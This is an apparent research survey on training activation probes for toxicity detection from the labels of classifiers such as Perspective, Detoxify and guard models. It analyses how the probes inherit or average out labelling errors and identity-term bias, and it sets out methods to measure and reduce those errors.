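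But when Umbrela also graded the reordered results, twelve systems scored above 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. By human judgment, the same systems scored 0.68 to 0.72. Umbrela and the human judges also disagreed about which system was better in 18% of pairs, more than twice the rate before the reordering. Using Umbrela in the search systems was useful, but it made Umbrela's grades a misleading test of those systems.

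These numbers don't carry over to toxicity, but a toxicity classifier can also be used to label both training and test data. Detoxify's labels might help train a good probe and still be the wrong way to measure its quality. Testing against Perspective's labels instead would only partly solve the problem, since the two classifiers share training data.

### When copying the classifier is the goal

If a researcher only wants a version of an existing classifier that takes less compute to run, agreement with that classifier is the right measure. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) warns about circular tests, but also predicts that the model that ranks documents will be much smaller than the model that judges them, for example because developers trained the small one to imitate a large one. Dietz and colleagues accept circular tests in limited cases, such as when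 the goal is to make a system more efficient.

Probes suit checking for harmful content because they use activations the language model has already computed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) uses linear probes to check a language model's response as it is being written. One flag blocks the rest of the response, so the training method heavily penalises confident false positives. The probes in *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) have 12.6 million parameters, less than 0.2% as many as Llama-3.1-8B, the language model they monitor. They reached F1 scores of 99%, 83% and 84% on three benchmarks of harmful content.

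The amount of computation a probe saves depends on the classifier it replaces. Detoxify's "unbiased" model has only about 1.5% as many parameters as an 8-billion-parameter language model, so running it alongside one adds little computation. Replacing a separate safety model as large as the language model itself would save far more. Unlike Perspective, a probe also doesn't require sending private text to an outside service.

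A paper with this goal should state it and name the classifier, its version and the threshold. Detoxify's labels can support the claim that the probe gives the same label as Detoxify's "unbiased" model on 95% of new responses, but not the claim that the probe detects toxicity with 95% accuracy. If Detoxify is 80% accurate on those responses, the probe's accuracy is at most 85%.

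## Which labelling errors a probe learns and which it averages out

A probe can make more errors than its labelling classifier on one kind of text and fewer on another. This depends mainly on how often the classifier mislabels that kind of text and how well the probe can tell such texts apart. For example, if Perspective marks 70 of 100 harmless sentences about deaf people as toxic, a probe trained on those labels may flag all 100. If Perspective marks only 30 of them, the probe might flag none.

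### One hundred harmless sentences

Call a probe *coarse* if it can't tell these sentences apart and so has to give all 100 the same score, *p*. With 70 toxic labels and 30 non-toxic ones, the total penalty in training is

−70 log *p* − 30 log(1 − *p*)

The penalty is smallest, at 61.1, when *p* is 0.7, the share of sentences that Perspective labelled toxic. It is 69.3 at 0.5 and 76.5 at 0.9. With a threshold of 0.5, a probe that gives a score of 0.7 flags every sentence, and it is wrong each time, even on the 30 sentences that Perspective labelled correctly. If Perspective had labelled only 30 sentences toxic, the best score would be 0.3, and the probe would flag nothing and be right about every sentence. In both cases the probe matches 70 of Perspective's 100 labels.

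A real dataset would also contain abuse of deaf people. Suppose it has 60 abusive sentences and 100 harmless ones, and the probe can't tell them apart. Even if Perspective flags only 30 of the harmless sentences, along with 57 of the abusive ones, 87 of the 160 labels (54%) are toxic. Because that is a majority, the probe flags all 160 sentences, including the 70 harmless ones that Perspective didn't flag.

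A probe can learn to flag non-toxic comments even when every label is correct. In Jigsaw's Wikipedia data, 58% of comments with the word "gay" were toxic, so a probe that could recognise only that word would flag them all.

### Errors that cancel out and errors that don't

For any set of activations **a**, a well-fitted probe estimates the probability that the *classifier* would call the text toxic. This depends on the true class and on two error rates:

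P(label = toxic | **a**) = *t*(1 − ρ₊) + (1 − *t*)ρ₋

*t* is the probability that a text with these activations really is toxic, ρ₊ is the share of toxic texts that the classifier labels non-toxic, and ρ₋ is the share of non-toxic texts that it labels toxic. In the first example, *t* is 0 and ρ₋ is 0.7, so the formula gives 0.7. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) uses the same two rates and distinguishes errors with constant rates from errors whose rates vary with the text.

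If both rates equal the same number ρ for every text, the formula simplifies to

P(label = toxic | **a**) = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)*t*

When ρ is below one half, the score is above 0.5 exactly when *t* is. For example, with 20% of labels flipped at random, a text with a 60% chance of being toxic gets a score of 0.56, and a text with a 40% chance gets 0.44. The scores move towards 0.5 but don't cross it, so the best decision is the same as with perfect labels.

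Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, trace this kind of random error to work by Angluin and Laird in 1988. They prove that equal rates are the only pattern of errors that is harmless for every possible set of texts. If people would agree completely on the true class of each text, it is enough for correct labels to outnumber wrong ones for every kind of text.

Random errors still increase the number of labels a probe needs. If 30% of labels are flipped at random, the difference between the two classes shrinks to 40% of its original size (1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4). By Zhu and colleagues' error bounds, a researcher would need about six times as many labels to compensate (1 ÷ 0.4² = 6.25).

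When the rates are constant but unequal, the probe's effective threshold moves. It flags a text when

*t* > (½ − ρ₋) ÷ (1 − ρ₋ − ρ₊)

The error rates that *Lost in Moderation* measured for Perspective give an estimate of how much labelling errors affect a probe. The estimate assumes, as a simplification, that every text in a dataset is equally likely to be mislabelled.

| Dataset | Harmless texts flagged (ρ₋) | Hateful texts missed (ρ₊) | Probability of hate above which the probe flags a text |
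|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | 3.3% | 20.9% | 62% |
| HateXplain | 42.3% | 20.6% | 21% |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | 21.8% | 55.0% | Never flags |
| ToxiGen | 1.2% | 75.4% | Never flags |

On ToxiGen, even a text that is certainly hateful has only a 25% chance of a toxic label, so a well-fitted probe with a threshold of 0.5 would flag nothing. Constant error rates don't change how the probe ranks the texts, provided that the false positive and false negative rates add up to less than 1, so a lower threshold would recover the right decisions. Natarajan and colleagues showed in 2013 how to correct the training loss instead, but their method requires knowing both error rates.

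Changing the threshold cannot correct errors that concentrate on one recognisable kind of text. If the classifier flags 70% of harmless sentences about deaf people and 60% of real insults, the probe ranks the harmless sentences above the insults. Zhu and colleagues prove that where wrong labels outnumber correct ones, no method that learns only from those labels can guarantee better results than guessing without further assumptions about the errors.

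Their experiments also show how much error a linear classifier can average out. They trained logistic regressions on the features of a frozen image model, much as one would train a probe. In one set of labels for photographs of ten kinds of object, human annotators had mislabelled 40% of the images. The classifier trained on these labels still classified 95.7% of test images correctly, only three percentage points fewer than with the annotators' combined labels. Zhu and colleagues estimate that the mistakes changed the most common label for at most 4% of images. The correct label can remain the most common even at high error rates because wrong answers are spread over nine alternatives, whereas with two classes every mistake adds to the same wrong answer.

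Unlike a tired annotator, a classifier also makes the same mistake every time it labels a given text. In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) therefore object to treating a model's errors as random noise, because the probability of a wrong label for any given text is either 0 or 1. The formula above still works because ρ₊ and ρ₋ are shares among all the texts that the probe can't tell apart. An error averages out only if the probe can't tell the mislabelled texts from similar texts with correct labels.

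### Why a finer probe copies more

Suppose 60 of the 100 harmless sentences about deaf people are short and 40 are long, and Perspective flags 54 of the short ones and 16 of the long ones, for the same total of 70. If the probe can detect length from the activations, it gives the short sentences a score of 0.9 and the long ones 0.4. A probe that can detect more features could pick up everything that Perspective responds to.

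| What the probe can read | Harmless sentences flagged | Labels that match Perspective's |
|---|---|---|
| Only that the sentence is about deaf people | 100 | 70 |
| Length as well | 60 | 78 |
| Everything Perspective responds to | 70 | 100 |

Agreement with Perspective rises at each step, but the number of false positives falls and then rises again. If Perspective flags only 30 sentences, a finer probe is worse from the start. Suppose there are 30 short sentences, and Perspective flags 25 of them and 5 longer ones. The coarse probe flags nothing, while the probe that uses sentence length flags all 30 short ones.

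A probe that reads more activations than it has training texts can also memorise individual wrong labels. These memorised errors make the probe less accurate on new texts but don't give it a recognisable bias. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, a neural network trained end to end got steadily worse as the share of wrong labels rose, while linear classifiers on frozen features hardly changed. The penalty on large weights gives a probe some of the same protection, but much less against an error pattern that recurs in hundreds of texts, because modest weights can fit it.

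### Which known errors a probe can read

A probe is most likely to copy labelling errors involving **profanity**. Cho and colleagues' insult and obscenity probes showed that swear words and insults are easy to detect in the activations. If Detoxify flags most harmless sentences that contain such words, as the 99.70% for the "stupid essay" suggests, then both coarse and fine probes will learn to flag them. The activations may also distinguish a joke from an attack, but that difference doesn't help a probe predict the labels if both are labelled "toxic".

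Probes can read **identity terms** just as easily, so whether they learn these errors depends more on the error rate, which varies with when Perspective produced the labels. A probe trained on labels from its early versions would probably flag plain statements about gay people. By 2024, Perspective flagged only 1.2% of the harmless texts in ToxiGen. A probe would average out errors that rare unless they were concentrated in a narrower group that it could recognise. On HateXplain, however, Perspective flagged 42% of the harmless posts and 79% of the hateful ones. Training labels from HateXplain would be 61% toxic, so a probe that couldn't separate harmless posts from hateful ones would flag every post.

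Whether a probe learns a **dialect** error can depend on how the researcher collected the texts. A probe that could detect only whether a tweet was in African-American English would flag nothing if it learned from Perspective's labels for a random sample of tweets. But if it learned from the keyword-search dataset, in which human raters had labelled most tweets in the dialect offensive, it could treat the dialect itself as evidence of toxicity. A probe that can recognise individual words could learn a narrower error from either sample, because words such as "ass" raise Perspective's score in otherwise harmless sentences.

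Errors from **truncation** are more likely to average out. Perspective processed only the first 501 characters, so the label of a long post depends on where the abuse is. If a 1,000-character post has one insult at a random position, the insult falls within the processed text about half the time. A probe that averages activations over all tokens probably can't locate the insult precisely, but it can detect it. If most posts in the dataset are short, most posts with insults are labelled correctly, and the probe may flag insults in long posts that Perspective missed. But in a dataset of 2,000-character posts, three quarters of the posts with one randomly placed insult would be labelled "non-toxic", and the probe would learn to ignore such insults.

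**Drift** leaves no trace in the text, since the same sentence can get a toxic label in 2020 and a non-toxic one in 2023. Suppose the older version flags 90% of a certain kind of harmless text and the newer one flags 10%. If 70% of the labels come from the older version, 66% of these texts have toxic labels (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1), and a coarse probe flags them all. If only 30% do, the share is 34% and the probe flags none. The probe can separate the versions only if the texts they labelled differ, for example if the older labels are all on web pages and the newer ones on chatbot replies. When all the labels come from one version, there is nothing to average, and the probe learns that version's errors like any others.

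### When a student corrects its teacher

The best evidence that a probe might correct Perspective's errors is still *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns et al., 2023), in which large language models outperformed the smaller models that had labelled their training data. Later theory explains when to expect a *student* to improve on its *teacher*, the model that supplies the labels.

*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists the usual explanations for why a student model can outperform the teacher that labelled its data. The student may be able to represent more than the teacher, its training may have a stronger penalty on complexity, or the training may stop before the student has learned the teacher's errors. A probe on a large language model could meet all of these conditions. The model's activations probably contain information that Perspective lacks,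 the probe's training includes a penalty on its weights, and the probe often learns from only a few hundred labels.

A student model's advantage over its teacher can disappear with more labels. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) found that language models outperformed a smaller teacher only when training text was limited. With enough text, the student matched the teacher, because a larger model can represent everything the smaller one does. A logistic regression probably can't represent all of Perspective, so it would converge to the closest approximation it can express.

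Students also benefit from what they learned before they saw the teacher's labels. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) attributes the gains to the student and teacher having complementary knowledge, so a student with 60% accuracy could reach 75% after training on labels from a teacher with 70%. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) adds that too much training on the teacher's labels can erase the student's earlier skills. Training a probe can't erase the language model's skills, because it leaves the model unchanged. But the probe itself starts with no skill at recognising toxicity. It can draw on the model's knowledge only through the activations, and the labels determine how it uses them.

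Lang and colleagues ran an experiment that resembles training a probe on labels from a crude toxicity classifier. They labelled film reviews as positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", and negative if it appeared less often. They then trained a linear classifier on sentence embeddings with these labels, repeating the training five times. The table gives the highest error rate from the five runs.

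| Reviews that contain one of the words | Rule's error rate | Student's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 4% |
| Positive | 33% | 35% |

The student corrected most of the rule's mistakes on negative reviews. On positive reviews, it was wrong slightly more often than the rule, even though the rule had labelled two thirds of them correctly. The student disagreed with the rule on up to 29% of the positive reviews, so it wasn't simply copying, but it added about as many mistakes as it corrected. A student that can partly recognise which texts the teacher gets wrong may therefore not correct those errors, even when fewer than half of the teacher's labels are wrong.

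Lang and colleagues explain the difference by looking at paraphrases. Suppose Perspective wrongly flags "I am a woman who is deaf" but correctly labels several paraphrases of it. If the probe gives paraphrases similar scores, it can't reproduce the error without also getting the other sentences wrong, so training favours correcting it. If Perspective flags nearly every version, too few paraphrases have correct labels to counter the error. In the film-review data, mislabelled negative reviews had stronger links of this kind to correctly labelled ones than mislabelled positive reviews did.

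Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact account for linear probes fitted with squared error, such as one that predicts Perspective's raw score instead of a 0 or 1. They divide the teacher's error into a part that the student can represent, which it inherits, and a part that it can't, which it filters out. In the basic case:

teacher's error = inherited error + filtered error

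student's error = inherited error + *A*

*A* is the error the probe would have even with perfect labels, because a linear function of the activations can't predict toxicity perfectly. The probe is more accurate than its labeler only if the labeler error it filters out is larger than *A*. Suppose Perspective's average squared error is 0.10, the probe inherits 0.06 of it and filters out 0.04, and *A* is 0.02. The probe's error is then 0.08, which is lower than Perspective's. If the probe could represent all of Perspective's errors, it would inherit the full 0.10, and its own error would be 0.12.

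A more accurate teacher is therefore not always better to learn from. In one of Li and Cai's examples, the teachers' average error is 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. They also construct two situations with identical texts, teacher labels and trained students, where the student does better than its teacher in one and worse in the other. A researcher can't determine which situation applies from text labelled only by Perspective, however much of it there is, so some human labels are necessary.

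The theory also suggests caution about adding more text on minority groups. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, trained student classifiers on frozen image models, using labels from a weaker teacher model. In one of their four datasets, which contains photographs of birds, the background matched the type of bird in all but 5% of the original training images. When the teacher had learned from such unbalanced data, students whose images had the same imbalance outperformed it in all four datasets. The improvement shrank as the students' images became more balanced, because the teacher was then labelling many more of the images it handled badly.

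Suppose a researcher adds thousands of harmless sentences about gay people to a probe's training data and labels them with an early version of Perspective, which had seen few such sentences in its own training. Jigsaw also added harmless text to reduce identity-term bias, but that worked because the text had correct labels. Wrong labels with high scores may do particular damage. The probe is analogous to a student model trained on a teacher's labels, and *Trust Functions* (2026) cites evidence that confident errors can destabilise a student's training when the new data differ from the teacher's training data. It also cites evidence that students of weak teachers generally still perform worse than models trained on true labels.

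### Tests against human labels

An appendix to *Data, Data Everywhere* (Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2024) contains what looks like a direct comparison between Perspective and a student model. The Nvidia researchers needed to score billions of web pages, far more than Perspective's request limits allowed, so they trained their own toxicity classifier. On 500 documents rated by people, it had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.85 for Perspective.

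But human raters, not Perspective, labelled this classifier's training data (320,000 comments from Jigsaw's first two competitions), so the result can't show whether a student copies or corrects Perspective. Its scores still had a correlation of 0.8 with Perspective's on 50,000 web documents, perhaps because the two had learned from some of the same comments.

In the same appendix, Parmar and colleagues do compare a classifier with the source of most of its training labels, but the task was sorting web pages into 27 subjects, such as finance or sports. A Google service had labelled one million of the training documents, and the other 500,000 were Wikipedia articles. On 500 documents labelled by people, the classifier was right 77.9% of the time and Google's service 77.5%, a difference of two documents. The classifier therefore matched the service but didn't clearly improve on it. It was a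 whole neural network rather than a probe, and subjects are less contentious than toxicity.

Average accuracy can't show whether a probe has learned a labeler's bias about identity terms, because an average can hide errors about a single group. Hartmann and colleagues argue that models trained on Perspective's labels inherit its biases, but they didn't test a probe.

The claim that a probe trained on Perspective's or Detoxify's labels will flag harmless sentences because they name a group is therefore an inference, not yet a measured result. The inference is well supported where the classifier flags most such sentences, as early versions of Perspective seem to have done for some terms. It is much weaker for Perspective's labels from 2024, which contain this error less often. Detoxify's current "unbiased" model has no published false positive rates for individual identity terms on which to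 base a prediction.

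## How to find and reduce inherited errors in a probe

Researchers can find many of the errors in a probe trained on Perspective's or Detoxify's labels before paying anyone to judge a text. The checks below start with the cheapest.

### Run identity templates through the probe

Template sentences such as "I am a deaf person, ask me anything" don't need human labels, because their wording makes clear whether they are harmless. The researcher runs each sentence through the language model, takes activations from the same layer and token positions used to train the probe, and records the probe's score. If the probe was trained on a chatbot's replies, the sentence should go where a reply would, because activations depend on the preceding text.

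For each identity term, the researcher then calculates the false positive rate and BPSN AUC for both the probe and the classifier that labelled its data. BPSN AUC is the probability that a toxic sentence without the term scores higher than a harmless sentence with it. Detoxify can score new templates at any time. For Perspective, the archive has scores from 2026 for Dixon and colleagues' templates.

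Some invented false positive rates show how to read the comparison:

| Classifier | Probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 85% | The probe learned the classifier's error and extended it to similar sentences |
| 30% | 2% | The error averaged out |
| 3% | 40% | The probe links the term to toxicity for another reason, perhaps because most training texts with the term were real abuse |

If the probe's false positive rate is high but its BPSN AUC is close to 1, the ranking is fine and a higher threshold will remove most of the errors. Choosing the threshold that gives the best overall F1 can cause such errors. Becker and colleagues did this for each hate-speech classifier, and nearly all the classifiers then flagged many harmless texts about gay people, including one that began "Gay people are awesome". The problem didn't appear in the original study's results, so Becker and colleagues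 attribute it to their thresholds.

Comparisons between groups need sentences that are identical except for the group they name. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four language models as judges on *HateCheck*. One model, GLM-5.3-Flash, wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. But 8 of its 13 mistakes on sentences about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which the test includes only for some groups. On the 96 harmless templates that exist for all seven groups, the excess for Black people shrank to 3.6 percentage points.

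The toxic templates are worth running too. *Lost in Moderation* found that commercial services often missed hate against disabled, Asian and Latino people, and a probe can learn to miss it as well.

### Test on comments that people have labelled

Civil Comments has 450,000 comments with human labels for both toxicity and the groups they mention, so a researcher can test a probe on them without collecting new labels. The researcher should use comments that neither the probe nor Detoxify was trained on. Even on those, Perspective API and Detoxify probably make fewer errors than on other text, because both learned from comments of this kind.

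Comparing the false positive rate for each group avoids two problems with demographic parity, which compares the share of each group's comments that a classifier flags, whether or not the comments are toxic. *Watching the AI Watchdogs* (Achara and Chhabra, 2025) compared four commercial classifiers on these comments, using demographic parity among other measures, and found the widest gaps for sexual orientation. Raters found 28.4% of comments about homosexuality toxic and 22.8% of those about heterosexuality, so a classifier that matched the raters exactly would still show a gap of about 6 points. A Google language service had the smallest gaps, perhaps partly because it flagged more comments than the others.

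How many harmless comments does such a rate require? If the researcher expects a rate *p* of about 10% and wants to be within *e* = 3 percentage points of the truth with 95% confidence, the usual formula gives

n = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *e*² = 3.84 × 0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 0.03² ≈ 384

If the probe flags 38 of the 384 comments, the true rate is probably between 7% and 13%. With only 50 comments at the same flag rate, the range would be about 2% to 18%. Each group needs its own 384 comments, so ten groups need 3,840. A probe tends to treat sentences from the same template alike, so 384 sentences built from ten templates give much less information than 384 separate comments.

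Civil Comments has enough harmless comments for the larger groups. For another kind of text, such as chatbot replies, people have to confirm that each text is harmless. If 28.4% of the texts are toxic, they must judge about 536 to find 384 harmless ones.

The same data allows a more direct test of inheritance. A researcher can train one probe on the human labels and another on the classifier's labels for the same comments, using identical activations and settings. If the first probe wrongly flags 5% of harmless comments about gay people and the second flags 14%, the extra 9 points must come from the labels or from chance, because nothing else differs. Perspective's archived scores cover Civil Comments, so this experiment will remain possible after the service closes.

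### Train a second probe on another classifier's labels

A researcher who has no human labels for the right kind of text can relabel the training texts with a second classifier, train a second probe on those labels, and read the texts on which the two probes disagree. This at least shows which decisions depend on the choice of classifier. If only one probe flags "My neighbour is deaf", the labels it was trained on are the likely cause.

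Two probes also differ by chance, so the researcher needs a baseline from two probes trained on different samples of the first classifier's labels. The researcher should compare the probes' decisions rather than their weights, because weights differed widely even among Wehner and Fritz's ten probes trained on Detoxify's labels.

Agreement between two classifiers is harder to interpret if they share training data, as Perspective and Detoxify do. A labeller with a different origin is a better choice. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of 21 language models, found that when outputs were borderline, estimates of how often the models complied with harmful requests depended strongly on the judge. It recommends using several different kinds of evaluator.

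### Have people judge the disagreements

The first check that requires new human judgments can use only a few hundred of them. Suppose a probe and the classifier that labeled its training data disagree on 500 of 10,000 texts. People judge a random 200 of the 500, without knowing which label came from which system, and agree with the probe on 120. The probe is therefore right in an estimated 60% of disagreements, with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, and the classifier is right in the other 40%. Since the two disagree on 5% of texts, the probe is more accurate overall by 0.05 × (0.6 − 0.4), or 1 percentage point. With the margin of error, the difference is between about 0.3 and 1.7 points. Measuring a difference this small with a random sample of all the texts would take thousands of judgments.

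These judgments can't reveal inherited errors, because the probe and the classifier agree on the texts where those errors occur. Some judgments should therefore go to texts that name a group and that both flag as toxic. If 40 of 100 such texts are harmless, the two share a serious error. Veiled abuse that both miss takes far more judgments to find, because it is scattered among many harmless texts.

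### Change the labels or the balance of the data

The most direct remedy is to replace some of the classifier's labels with human ones, starting with texts that name a group. In the earlier example, Perspective marked 70 of 100 harmless sentences about deaf people as toxic. If people relabel 30 of the 100 at random, they will correct about 21 labels and leave about 49 sentences marked as toxic. Because that is just under half, a probe that can't tell the sentences apart will go from flagging all 100 to flagging none. Real data needs more relabelling, because it also contains abuse of deaf people and because a probe that can distinguish between the sentences can still learn the uncorrected errors.

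Adding 41 harmless sentences about deaf people would have the same effect, since 70 toxic labels out of 141 is also just under half. The researcher has to label them non-toxic directly, as Dixon and colleagues did with encyclopedia passages, because Perspective would mark most of them toxic.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity*, got a similar result without any new text, by changing how much each comment counts in training. A comment's weight is

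*w* = share of all comments with its label ÷ share of comments with its identity term that have its label

By their count, 57.4% of the Wikipedia comments with "gay" are toxic, against 9.6% of all comments. A harmless comment with "gay" therefore gets a weight of 0.904 ÷ 0.426, or 2.1, and a toxic one 0.096 ÷ 0.574, or 0.17. After weighting, "gay" no longer predicts the label. (The researchers also took length into account.)

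| Training data | Method | False positive equality difference | AUC on ordinary comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | None | 7.41 | 0.960 |
| | Added text | 5.29 | 0.959 |
| | Weights | 4.80 | 0.956 |
| Civil Comments | None | 3.09 | 0.928 |
| | Added text | 0.18 | 0.928 |
| | Weights | 0.09 | 0.922 |

The first two rows equal Dixon and colleagues' results divided by ten, which supports the explanation that the implausibly large totals in their paper covered ten training runs. On Civil Comments, weighting also lowered the false positive rate over all template sentences from 3.5% to 0.1%, so it made the classifier both more accurate and more even.

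Zhang and colleagues trained whole classifiers on human labels, but weighting the training examples would also remove the correlation between a term and Perspective's labels, because the weights are calculated the same way whether or not the labels are right. However, the method assumes that comments about every group are equally likely to be toxic. If a group does receive more abuse, training gives too little weight to attacks on it.

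### Correct the loss for known error rates

A noise-corrected loss leaves the labels as they are and changes what they train the probe to estimate. Ordinary training fits *p*, the probe's estimate that a text is toxic, directly to the labels. The corrected version fits *p*(1 − ρ₊) + (1 − *p*)ρ₋, the chance that the classifier would label the text toxic. As before, ρ₊ is the share of toxic texts that the classifier misses and ρ₋ the share of harmless texts that it flags. If the probe can't tell a set of texts apart and a share *s* of them have toxic labels, the result is

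*p* = (*s* − ρ₋) ÷ (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)

For the sentences about deaf people, *s* is 0.7. If the researcher knows that Perspective flags 70% of harmless sentences of this kind, *p* is 0, which is correct. But if the researcher uses Perspective's average error rates on Civil Comments, 3.3% for harmless texts and 20.9% for hateful ones, *p* is 0.667 ÷ 0.758, or 0.88, which is worse than the uncorrected 0.7. With a false positive rate of 3.3%, the formula counts nearly all the toxic labels as correct.

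The correction therefore needs separate error rates for each group, and measuring each false positive rate takes human judgments of about 384 harmless texts. A researcher could also add those judgments directly to the training data, but the corrected loss has the advantage of using them to account for labeling errors in thousands of other texts.

### Remove identity information from the activations

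Another remedy stops the probe from detecting that a text names a group. The researcher averages the activations of texts that mention gay people, subtracts the average for texts that don't, and scales the difference to length 1. Call the result **v**. The probe then uses

**a**′ = **a** − (**v** · **a**)**v**

in place of **a**. Both sets of texts now have the same average activations, and a logistic regression fitted to them can't predict which texts mention gay people any better than a constant guess.

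But the probe may need that information to recognise real attacks. "That's so gay" is an insult only because of the word "gay", which the method hides. Cho and colleagues' probe for identity hate was closest to the names of groups, so removing those directions could take away much of what the probe uses.

Swapping identity terms in training data is a related remedy that has had mixed results. *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025) found that classifiers trained on swapped copies treated groups more evenly in harmless sentences but less evenly in toxic ones. Garg and colleagues' strictest penalty on unequal scores had a similar drawback. A researcher who removes identity information should therefore count missed attacks on each group before and after removing it.

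### Keep the scores

A probe can be trained on Perspective's score instead of a 0 or 1 label, which takes no extra labeling because Perspective already returns the score. Suppose Perspective gives half of a set of similar harmless sentences a score of 0.55 and the other half 0.3. With a threshold of 0.5, half of the sentences are labeled toxic, so a probe trained on the labels gives them a score of 0.5, right at the threshold. A probe trained on the scores gives them the average, 0.425, and doesn't flag them.

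This helps only with errors near the threshold. It does almost nothing for the "stupid essay" sentence, which Detoxify scored close to 1. It probably also helps less with Detoxify than with Perspective. When Becker and colleagues varied the threshold, Detoxify's F1 hardly changed over a wide range, while Perspective's rose to a peak and then fell. They infer that more of Perspective's scores lie in the middle of the range.

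### Language-model judges and guard models

With Perspective closing, many researchers will switch to a *language-model judge*, a general model that labels text according to a prompt, or a *guard model*, a language model trained to classify text against a list of harms. These can be more accurate on average than the older classifiers. When Becker and colleagues had GPT-5-mini relabel the HateBench texts, it flagged 18% of the harmless ones and missed 8% of the hateful ones. Both rates are lower than those the original study reported for Perspective and Detoxify. But GPT-5-mini's F1 ranged from 0.75 for texts about Asian people to 0.96 for texts about Christians.

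Judges also make errors. Wang and Song's four models all had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless sentences) above 0.95. Yet Hy4 Preview missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash 4.4 points more often. Hy4 labeled "I really can't stand women like you" as a personal dislike, but labeled the same sentence about trans people as hate speech.

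*HateCheck*'s definition of hate speech lists sex as a protected characteristic, but adding the definition to the prompt didn't reliably reduce the gap. The definition doesn't list immigration status, and Hy4's excess misses for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points when it was added. Most differences in false positives disappeared when the sentences were identical, so the main identity error here was close to the reverse of early Perspective's.

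Large language models also make the dialect error. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, wrote 20 short messages in both standard and African-American English and had 19 models label each version as toxic or not. Twenty pairs is a small sample, but 18 of the models labeled the African-American English versions toxic more often. The average gap was 9 percentage points. Törnberg warns that a small set of human labels is unlikely to expose the problem. If 25 of 500 checked texts are in African-American English, a gap of 9 points changes only two or three labels.

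Guard models have similar weaknesses. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran three of them on sentences from web pages:

| Guard model | Flagged when the sentence mentions transgender people | Flagged when it mentions cisgender people |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 38.1% | 21.5% |
| MD-Judge | 48.1% | 33.0% |
| Qwen3Guard | 68.3% | 43.6% |

These rates are far higher than on ordinary text because the sample contained only sentences that at least one older filter had flagged. The sentences also differed in more than the group they mentioned, so some of the gap may be justified. Two annotators judged 500 sentences and would have kept 91.3% of the content that a guard model flagged, but that sample deliberately included many cases on which the systems disagreed.

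Llama Guard's "unsafe" label covers more than toxicity. On sentences that no filter had flagged, more than two thirds of its unsafe labels were for intellectual property or privacy. A researcher who treats every unsafe label as toxic will train the probe partly to detect these other categories.

Moderation systems and general models both have difficulty with reclaimed slurs. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested four of each on 300 posts that members of the affected communities had judged. None reliably agreed with the communities, and all did worst on language reclaimed by Black speakers. Adding definitions to the prompt changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. Most of these models date from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

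A probe trained on a judge's labels has the same limit as one trained on Perspective's labels. If Hy4 labels both the training and test data, a probe that correctly flags "I really can't stand women like you" is marked wrong, because Hy4 doesn't flag it. Becker and colleagues may have seen a related effect. The TweetHate classifier had the highest F1 on human labels, but OpenAI's moderation model came first on every measure on new texts labelled by GPT-5-mini. They attribute this to the two models' common origin. The texts had also changed, so the labels may not fully explain the change in ranking.

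### Fix the version and write it down

Hartmann and colleagues recommend that new projects use models with public weights and clear version numbers, and that new evaluations use human labels where possible. Suau and colleagues had already switched from Perspective to an open model.

A stored copy of an open model will give the same scores, with the same biases, years later. *How AI Fails* (2025) reports that Detoxify's "original" model gave an average toxicity score of 0.28 to texts in African-American English and 0.15 to texts in standard English. The two collections contain different texts, so dialect may not explain the whole gap.

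Guard models with public weights solve only part of the problem, because whoever writes the prompt decides what counts as toxic. Hartmann and colleagues therefore ask researchers to publish a judge's prompt and settings. They also criticise OpenAI's moderation service because the model can change while its name stays the same. Becker and colleagues were able to request a dated version, but OpenAI can withdraw that version, as it did with the previous model.

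One sentence can record how a probe's data were labelled: "We labelled the replies on 5 December 2026 with the toxicity output of Detoxify's 'unbiased' model (weights of 3 September 2021), at a threshold of 0.5." Publishing the individual scores as well lets other researchers try a different threshold without rerunning Detoxify.
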